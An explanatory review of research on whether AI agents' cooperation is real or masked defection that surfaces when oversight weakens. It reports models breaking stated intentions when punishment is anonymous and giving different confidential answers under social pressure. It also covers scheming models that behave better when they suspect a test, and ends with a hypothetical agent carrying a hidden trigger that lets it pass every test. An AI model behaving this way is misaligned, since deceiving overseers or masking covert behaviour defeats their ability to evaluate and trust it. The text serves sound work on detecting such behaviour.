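Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, report that honest models start to cheat when oversight weakens. In their game, five agents receive 20 tokens each round and choose how many to put into a common pot. One agent, the manager, sees each contribution and can spend tokens to punish or reward the workers, who see only the total. Agents can also send messages, and the researchers counted it as a lie when an agent contributed much less or more than it had said it would.

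There were three levels of oversight. In the first, everyone saw each punishment and the manager's reasons. In the second, only the punished agent knew about it. In the third, the punished agent could see that it had lost tokens but wasn't told who had taken them or why. The table shows the share of stated intentions that turned out to be false at the first and third levels:

| Model | Punishment visible to all | Anonymous punishment |
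|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok 3 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen Plus | 21.4% | 21.7% |

The researchers hid the manager's behaviour from the workers, but the manager still saw every contribution at all three levels. A worker who broke its word was as likely to be noticed as before, so the change doesn't test whether models defect when unobserved.

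Hiding punishments could still lower workers' estimate of the detection probability q. Workers who see the manager punish someone learn that it checks, while workers who never see a punishment may conclude that it doesn't. The extra lies would then be a response to weaker deterrence. But workers also learn less about what the manager expects when punishment is anonymous, so some of the "lies" may be changes of plan by agents that were unsure what to do.

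The differences may also be noise. Seyedin and colleagues ran each set-up only a few times and give no measure of variation. They warn against reading much into differences of a few percentage points. In five 20-round games with five agents, a rate of 2.4% is at most 12 false statements. The paper's text gives results for six models, but its appendix lists only four in the hidden and anonymous conditions.

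Two other experiments in the paper give an idea of how much results can vary. Both include groups of identical models playing without a manager or messages. Gemini contributed something in 96% of cases in the first experiment and 55.5% in the second, while DeepSeek did so in 64% and 97%. Contributions aren't the same measure as lies, but if results from what appears to be the same set-up can differ by 40 points, a change of 2 points could easily be chance.

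Seyedin and colleagues also present Grok as a model that cooperates once a manager can punish it. It contributed in 16% of cases without a manager and 100% with one. These rates fit a selfish agent responding to sanctions, but agents with a manager could also exchange messages. Messages alone raised Grok's contribution rate from 4.5% to 95%, so enforcement may have added very little.

The models in this study had no special training in cooperation, and their instructions were to maximise their own earnings.

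### Different answers off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to changing only visibility. Over five rounds, two copies of a language model discussed a decision such as whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. On each turn, the agent gave one answer that its partner would see and one that it was told would stay confidential. It had the same role and conversation history for both. The researchers recorded the confidential answers but never added them to the conversation.

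In some runs, the prompt gave the first agent a reason to keep its partner happy, such as a past favour or a grant that depended on the relationship. The agents had no instructions to agree, persuade or earn anything. The first agent's public and confidential answers supported different decisions 2.8% of the time without such a reason and 39.9% of the time with one. For the second agent, which had no such reason, the figure was 0.6%.

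The table shows the first agent's figures for each model:

| Model | No added pressure | Pressure from the past | Pressure from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4% | 13.3% | 12.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
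| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |

Each figure covers 75 pairs of answers from only 15 conversations, so small differences between models may not mean much, but the overall effect is too large to dismiss for that reason. Telling a model that its answer is confidential can't explain the effect by itself, because the models received the same assurance in the runs without added pressure. Extra background alone doesn't explain it either, since the two answers agreed 99.5% of the time when the added details strengthened the agent's original position.

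In some confidential answers, agents explained the difference. In a discussion about a promotion, one agent wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", although it still thought the evidence was insufficient. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs. This caution is reasonable because a model playing a junior colleague with a powerful sponsor may simply write what such a person would say in public and in private.

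Still, the study shows that what many models say depends on who they think will read it. Someone who reads only the public answers would misjudge how an agent assesses the decision.

It is less clear whether this extends to cooperation. The experiment had no payoff matrix, the agents only made statements and didn't act on them, and the researchers hadn't trained any social preference into them for the experiment. The confidential answer also wasn't necessarily the selfish one. The agent that doubted the promotion in private was arguably more responsible there than in public, where it went along with its partner. Being seen by a partner encouraged the kind of cooperation that can harm outsiders, as it might among sellers who keep their prices high, so a secret vote might have led to a better decision.

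### Models that recognise a test

The studies above tested models as their developers had released them, so they can't show whether training replaces defection or hides it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025) reports an experiment that did involve training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran the experiment.

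To reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall a written set of principles against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. This is closer to training a moral rule than to training altruism, since the principles concern honesty and openness and put no weight on another player's payoff. In this setting, the models might hide their own conduct from the people they worked for.

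The researchers then tested the models on 26 kinds of task that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. This evaluation awareness, as researchers call it, can make a test hard to interpret, because a model that would still prefer to act covertly may behave well when it suspects that someone is checking.

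A model's awareness of being tested can distort a result. For example, a model might act covertly 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 30% of cases, its overall rate of covert action is 14.3%. If training makes it suspect a test in 90% of cases and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to 2.9%, even though the model still acts covertly 20% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

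Schoen and colleagues tested whether awareness had this effect by altering the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became less common when the reasoning included recognition of a test, and more common when the researchers removed that recognition. So at least some of the models' good behaviour depended on their belief that they were being evaluated. This is the strongest evidence of masking in any of these studies, because the researchers changed the belief itself and the behaviour changed as a result.

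Greater awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though. Suppose training had changed only how often o3 suspected a test. Because awareness lowers the rate of covert actions, o3's rate when it didn't suspect a test must have been at least 13% before training. To bring the overall rate down to 0.4%, the trained model would have had to suspect a test in about 97% of cases. If it suspected one less often, training must also have changed how it behaved when it was aware, unaware or both. But a model may suspect a test without writing that down, so counting written suspicions can't settle the question. Schoen and colleagues conclude that they can't rule out awareness as a partial cause.

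## Tests that separate changed incentives from hidden defection

An agent has taken Bill's place and swaps caps every time. It may have a changed objective, follow a fixed habit, or be a defector hiding its aims. To find out which, a tester needs situations in which these three kinds of agent would choose differently. The simultaneous game makes this unnecessarily hard, because an inequity-averse agent may keep its cap out of distrust.

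### The second mover's choice

In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, Bill sees Rose's move before he makes his own. If he defects after she cooperates, distrust can't be the reason, because he already knows what she did.

Miettinen, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Revealed preferences in a sequential prisoners' dilemma*, had 96 students in Zurich play this game. Each student chose a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection, and a die later decided which choice counted. About 47% chose to return cooperation. First moves were a poorer guide to what students wanted. Of those who chose to defect in reply to either move, 29% still opened with cooperation, perhaps hoping the other player would return it.

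Bill now also expects the earlier fine of 3 points with probability q if he keeps both caps. If he is selfish, he still gives only when q is at least 1/3. If he is inequity-averse with β at one half, he values keeping at half of T, because Rose gets nothing. When T is 4, that is 2, so he gives at every q, including 0. If nobody is watching, he starts keeping once T exceeds 6. A habitual cooperator gives regardless of q and T.

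The table shows what each agent does after Rose has given:

| | q = 1/2, T = 4 | q = 0, T = 4 | q = 1/2, T = 7 | q = 0, T = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked defection (selfish) | gives | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Changed objective (β = 1/2) | gives | gives | gives | keeps |
| Fixed habit | gives | gives | gives | gives |

In these predictions, Bill compares only what the caps are worth when he judges inequality, and leaves out the fine. If he counted it, being fined would also shrink his lead, so the fine would deter him half as much, but every entry in the table would stay the same.

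Lowering q while T is 4 exposes the masked defector, and raising T while q is 0 exposes the habit.

A large enough temptation can also expose a masked defector that always thinks it may be observed. If the fine is certain, a selfish Bill keeps once T exceeds 6, while an inequity-averse Bill keeps only once T exceeds 12 (or 9 if he counts the fine when comparing points). The test relies on the fine being the only penalty he expects. An agent that expects its developer to retrain it for defecting may act as if F were far larger than 3, and the tester cannot know how much larger.

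The tester doesn't control q directly either, because q is the agent's own estimate. Telling an agent that nobody will check may not convince it, especially when somebody has obviously set up the game. It may work better to let the agent learn from experience, by playing many rounds in which half of all defections are fined, then many in which none are, and stating its estimate of q along the way. An agent that never defects will learn nothing about q from its own rounds, so it also has to see whether other players are fined when they defect.

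### Finding the switching point

Testing only T = 4 and T = 7 could mislead, because the inequity-averse Bill stops giving at T = 3/(1 − β), where β measures how much he minds being ahead. With a β of 0.8, he would give until T reached 15, so at 7 he would look like an agent that gives out of habit. An agent that still gives at 7 either has a β of at least 0.57 or isn't weighing the payoffs at all. Only higher values of T can separate the two, so the tester should raise T in steps.

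An altruist who values Rose's points as much as his own (w = 1) also switches at exactly 6, because a β of one half and a w of 1 rank Bill's options identically as long as he is ahead. Varying the payoffs while keeping him ahead therefore can't distinguish the two preferences, but observing his reply to defection can, because only the altruist still gives if Rose keeps her cap.

People respond to payoffs roughly as the test assumes. Lu and colleagues list human choices from an earlier experiment with six sequential dilemmas. In that experiment, 15% of people returned cooperation when an otherwise selfish player would need a β of 0.56 to do so, and 50% did when a β of 0.08 was enough.

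### Games that call for defection

The version of the game in which giving destroys the cap can also identify habitual cooperation. If Rose has given her cap, Bill gets 3 points by giving his and 4 by keeping it, while she gets 0 either way. An inequity-averse Bill with β at one half values these outcomes at 1.5 and 2, so he keeps his cap, as an altruist would, and only a habitual cooperator gives. The test works for any β below 1, so unlike raising T, it doesn't require the tester to guess how strong the agent's concern might be.

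This test requires the agent to understand the new game, so the tester should first ask it what each player will get from each action.

An agent that cares about outcomes should also make the same choice when the actions are relabeled or the instructions are in another language. Tennant and colleagues' fine-tuned model changed its choices when the actions were relabeled. To compare languages, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the same games in English and Vietnamese. In a three-player public-goods game, cooperation usually started higher and fell more slowly in English, so testing these models only in English would have overestimated how much they cooperate in Vietnamese.

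Huynh and colleagues also multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10, which shouldn't change the choices of an agent that acts on a fixed β or w. GPT-4o became more selfish as the stakes shrank, and Mistral Large tended to do the opposite. Some of this may be confusion about the payoffs, which the game stated as penalties to minimise. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes seemed to maximise them. When Lu and colleagues raised the value of a point from 50 cents to as much as $5,000 in their own games, GPT-4o's choices stayed about the same.

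### Last rounds and new partners

A selfish agent may cooperate only to keep its partner cooperating. If so, it should stop in a round it knows is the last, whereas an inequity-averse agent should continue to cooperate as long as it trusts its partner.

The models in Huynh and colleagues' public-goods game knew there would be ten rounds, and they contributed little by the end. Selfishness could explain this, but contributions fell over the whole game, and an agent that cooperates only with cooperators would also have cut back after seeing others do so. A cleaner test would have the agent move second in the final round, after its partner has cooperated. The agent then has no defection to retaliate against, and its partner can no longer punish it for defecting. If the agent still cooperates, it isn't doing so to influence its partner, although it may still be trying to avoid punishment by whoever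 runs the game.

An agent may also cooperate to protect a good reputation. The tester can remove this incentive by pairing the agent with a stranger who will never learn what it did before and can't tell anyone what it does now. It is better to make this change separately from the others. Hu and colleagues did not separate them in their final round.

Some defections in these tests will come from agents that aren't selfish. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2023) allows a person's aversion to being ahead to change when the other player has behaved well. Suppose Bill's β is normally 0.15 but rises to 0.35 when Rose chooses to give. That is above the running game's threshold of 0.25, so he returns her cap. If a coin toss decided her move instead, his β would stay at 0.15 and he would keep both caps. A tester who replaced Rose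 with a random device to simplify the test might conclude that Bill had only been pretending to be fair.

### Estimating preferences from many choices

A researcher who observes enough of an agent's choices can estimate the weights in its objective instead of looking for a single switch. Van Leeuwen and Alger did this for 136 people. Each person played both roles in 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games. The participants also stated what they expected other people to do.

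The researchers assumed that people value a strategy at

(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy − α × expected amount behind − β × expected amount ahead.

People sometimes make mistakes or act on things that the formula omits, so the researcher assumes that they choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing an option with value u is proportional to exp(u/λ), where λ measures how erratic the choices are. With β and λ both at one half and no fine, Bill returns cooperation 88% of the time when T is 4, 50% when T is 6 and 27% when T is 7. The researcher then estimates α, β, κ and λ by finding the values that make the observed choices most likely.

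The stated expectations are needed because the same first move can come from different preferences. Bill might open by giving because he feels everyone should, or because he is selfish and thinks Rose will respond well. Van Leeuwen and Alger found that most people's choices were compatible with some Kantian concern, usually alongside a dislike of being ahead of others, behind them, or both.

If an agent gives at every T, the data set no upper limit on β, because larger values fit its choices at least as well as smaller ones. The software may still report an estimate, even though an agent that cooperates out of habit has no β to estimate.

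A flexible theory can also fit almost any behaviour. Miettinen and colleagues compared six theories by the share of people whose choices each could explain. Pure self-interest explained about 28%, altruism 44% and inequity aversion 60%. A model of concern for total welfare, a model of reciprocity and *homo moralis* each explained 82% or 83%. But a theory in which everyone is indifferent between all options would explain 100%. The researchers therefore scored each theory by the share of actual behaviour it explains minus the share of possible behaviour it allows. The same correction would be useful for AI agents, since anyone who can choose α, β, w and κ freely after seeing the results can make most agents look principled.

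### Are the choices consistent?

Before estimating any weights, a researcher can check whether an agent's choices fit any stable ranking of outcomes. Andreoni and Miller applied this idea to altruism in 2002 by varying the price of giving.

Bill makes two decisions, each about how to divide 12 tokens between himself and Rose. In the first, each token he keeps is worth 1 point to him and each token he gives is worth 2 to Rose. He keeps ten and gives two, so he gets 10 points and she gets 4. In the second, each token he keeps is worth 2 points to him and each token he gives is worth 1 to her. He keeps two and gives ten, so he gets 4 points and she gets 10. In each decision, he could have reached the outcome he chose in the other and had three tokens left over. No ranking of outcomes in which more points are better can produce both choices.

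The general rule, which economists call the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), forbids such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of decisions. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices can come from maximising a well-behaved utility function exactly when the choices satisfy GARP.

A person can pass the test out of habit. If Bill always gave away half his tokens without looking at what they were worth, his choices would never violate GARP. A masked defector's choices under observation could also be perfectly consistent. The test is more useful when the researcher pools watched and unwatched choices. If Bill made the selfish division above in private and the generous one in public, each choice would pass on its own, but the two together would violate GARP.

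*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes coherence about economic content from invariance to features that shouldn't matter economically. The two need separate tests because an agent could rank outcomes consistently under each wording of a problem and still change its ranking when the wording changed.

### What estimates for language models show

In several estimates, language models' aversion to being ahead (β) is stronger than their aversion to being behind (α), the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume about people. Lu and colleagues estimate GPT-4o's β at 0.61 and its α at 0.04, compared with 0.24 and 0.16 for the human subjects. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a β of about 0.54 for Gemma, Google's family of open models, also above its α.

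The exact numbers are less certain. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, gives GPT-4o a β of 0.67 and an α of 0.18, citing the 2025 version of Lu and colleagues' study. The model that Lu and colleagues trained on purely selfish choices, where β and κ were both 0, had an estimated β of 0.22 and κ of 0.17. Either training didn't produce the intended preferences or the method mismeasured them, and we can't tell which from these choices alone.

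An estimate is more convincing if it predicts choices in a game it wasn't based on. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tried this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models played a public-goods game, a game about avoiding a shared loss and one about managing a common resource. In each game, the researchers told them the rule their partner would follow, so they had little reason for distrust. The models also completed 15 sets of standard choice tasks, such as dividing money between themselves and someone else.

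All three models valued the other player's money about as much as their own in the choice tasks, but gave it a weight close to zero in all three games. If these weights carried over to the running game, the choice-task weight would make cooperation dominant, while the weight from the games would leave a prisoner's dilemma. The models also earned more for themselves in the games than the choice tasks predicted. A developer who measured altruism by asking a model to divide some money would therefore have badly misjudged how it plays.

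The difference could arise because the models recognised a familiar test of generosity, or because the games were harder or felt more competitive. Abels and colleagues didn't vary whether anyone was watching, so the difference isn't evidence of masking. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the other two, which suggests that the models had learned something more general than a routine for each game.

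Their method also estimates tendencies unrelated to values, including short-sighted planning, random lapses and repeating the previous action. Without these estimates, a model that repeats itself might appear to have strong preferences. The repetition term has no effect on the first move of a game, so if a model opened every game with cooperation out of habit, the method could still attribute that move to its preferences.

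When Abels and colleagues told the models what to value, the estimates of the models' values broadly matched the instructions, though less reliably in some games. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the shared-loss game but 0.42 in the common-resource game. Even an explicitly instructed value may therefore need testing in every kind of situation where it is supposed to matter.

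### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the agent in Bill's place never defects in 300 unobserved trials. If its true defection rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a defection.

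A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 10,000 defections in a million decisions. The calculation also assumes independent trials. If a tester runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always gives the same answer to the same scenario, the tester has only 30 independent observations and the bound rises to about 9.5%.

The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. Suppose an agent defects 20% of the time when it believes nobody is watching, and never otherwise. If it believes this in only 2% of test trials, it defects in 0.4% of trials and has a 30% chance of getting through all 300 without defecting. The tester's claim that the rate is below 1% would be correct for the test. But if the agent believed nobody was watching in 90% of ordinary use, it would defect in 18% of cases there.

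More trials of the same kind would measure the 0.4% more precisely but wouldn't reveal the 18%. The tester would learn more by running fewer trials and varying how they try to convince the agent that it is alone.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning may show why two agents made the same choice. One agent might give because the recipient would otherwise have nothing, and the second because a fine seems likely. That second explanation would reveal masking even when the agent cooperated, which a record of choices could not do.

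A tester can also edit the agent's reasoning and see whether its choice changes, as Schoen and colleagues did with their models' suspicions of being tested. In the running game, the tester might insert the thought that nobody will check this round. If the agent then keeps both caps, its cooperation depended at least partly on being checked. If it still gives, it may not have believed the inserted thought.

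But a model may leave out its real reasons, perhaps because it has learned that certain reasons earn low rewards. Reading the reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, meaning it is harder to tell from the model's reasoning what it is doing or about to do. As monitorability falls, a tester can conclude less from reasoning that never mentions detection.

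### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, as it divided 100 units of money with a stranger. The model gave away 49% when the prompt described it as generous and 22% when a one-word change described it as selfish. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler components called features, to identify the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts.

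To test whether these features influenced the model's choices, they then set some of them to their values under the selfish prompt while the model was answering the generous one. Changing the features that were more active in reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen features from the less important part of the set reduced it by only 0.6 points.

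The researchers also combined the features into a single adjustment that they could apply in other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money. Applying the adjustment in the generous direction raised this to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the figure to 2.8%. The adjustment hardly affected the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model produce larger numbers.

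This is better evidence of a general disposition than cooperation in any one game, because a routine specific to dividing 100 units wouldn't respond the same way elsewhere. The nature of that disposition is less clear. In an ultimatum game, the "generous" adjustment made the model demand more before accepting an offer. An altruist has no reason to reject an offer and leave both players with less, so "fairness" or "equal division" may describe the features better than "altruism". The features might also represent the role of a generous person, since the researchers found them by asking the model to play one.

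Zhang and colleagues didn't compare watched and unwatched choices. A tester looking for masking could run the same interventions in both settings. If the fairness features drove giving only when q was high, and features representing surveillance had a large effect on the choice, masking would be a good explanation. The tester would need access to the network, which outsiders often don't have for commercial models. They would also need to find the right features, and searching with the words "generous" and "selfish" might miss the ones that represent the risk of getting caught.

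### A cue that the tester can't reproduce

Chen and colleagues propose using economic games to certify AI systems. They consider whether a developer could cheat with a program that recognises famous games and plays them fairly, much as some cars had "defeat devices", software that reduced emissions only during official tests. To prevent this, they suggest drawing each test from a very large set of payoffs, descriptions and settings, and keeping the chosen variants secret. A program that always plays fair could be caught, they argue, because its choices would ignore the payoffs. They would also treat software that detects tests as an attempt to evade the rules.

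These precautions would catch an agent that had memorised a few games or always cooperated, but not one that calculated what a fair player would do. Suppose an agent chooses exactly as Bill would with a β of one half, unless it sees a genuine payment authorisation from a bank, in which case it takes everything it can. If the tester can't produce such an authorisation, the agent will give when q is 0, keep when T is 7, ignore changes of label and satisfy GARP, and its estimated β will be one half. Running 300,000 trials instead of 300 won't expose it, because it makes the same choices as an agent that really is averse to inequality on every input the tester can produce.

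The network must still contain a mechanism that recognises the authorisation. Researchers could in principle find it by examining the network's internals, if they can identify a mechanism that stays inactive throughout their tests. Recording the agent's decisions in ordinary use would also capture the cue eventually, but the agent would then be taking real money.
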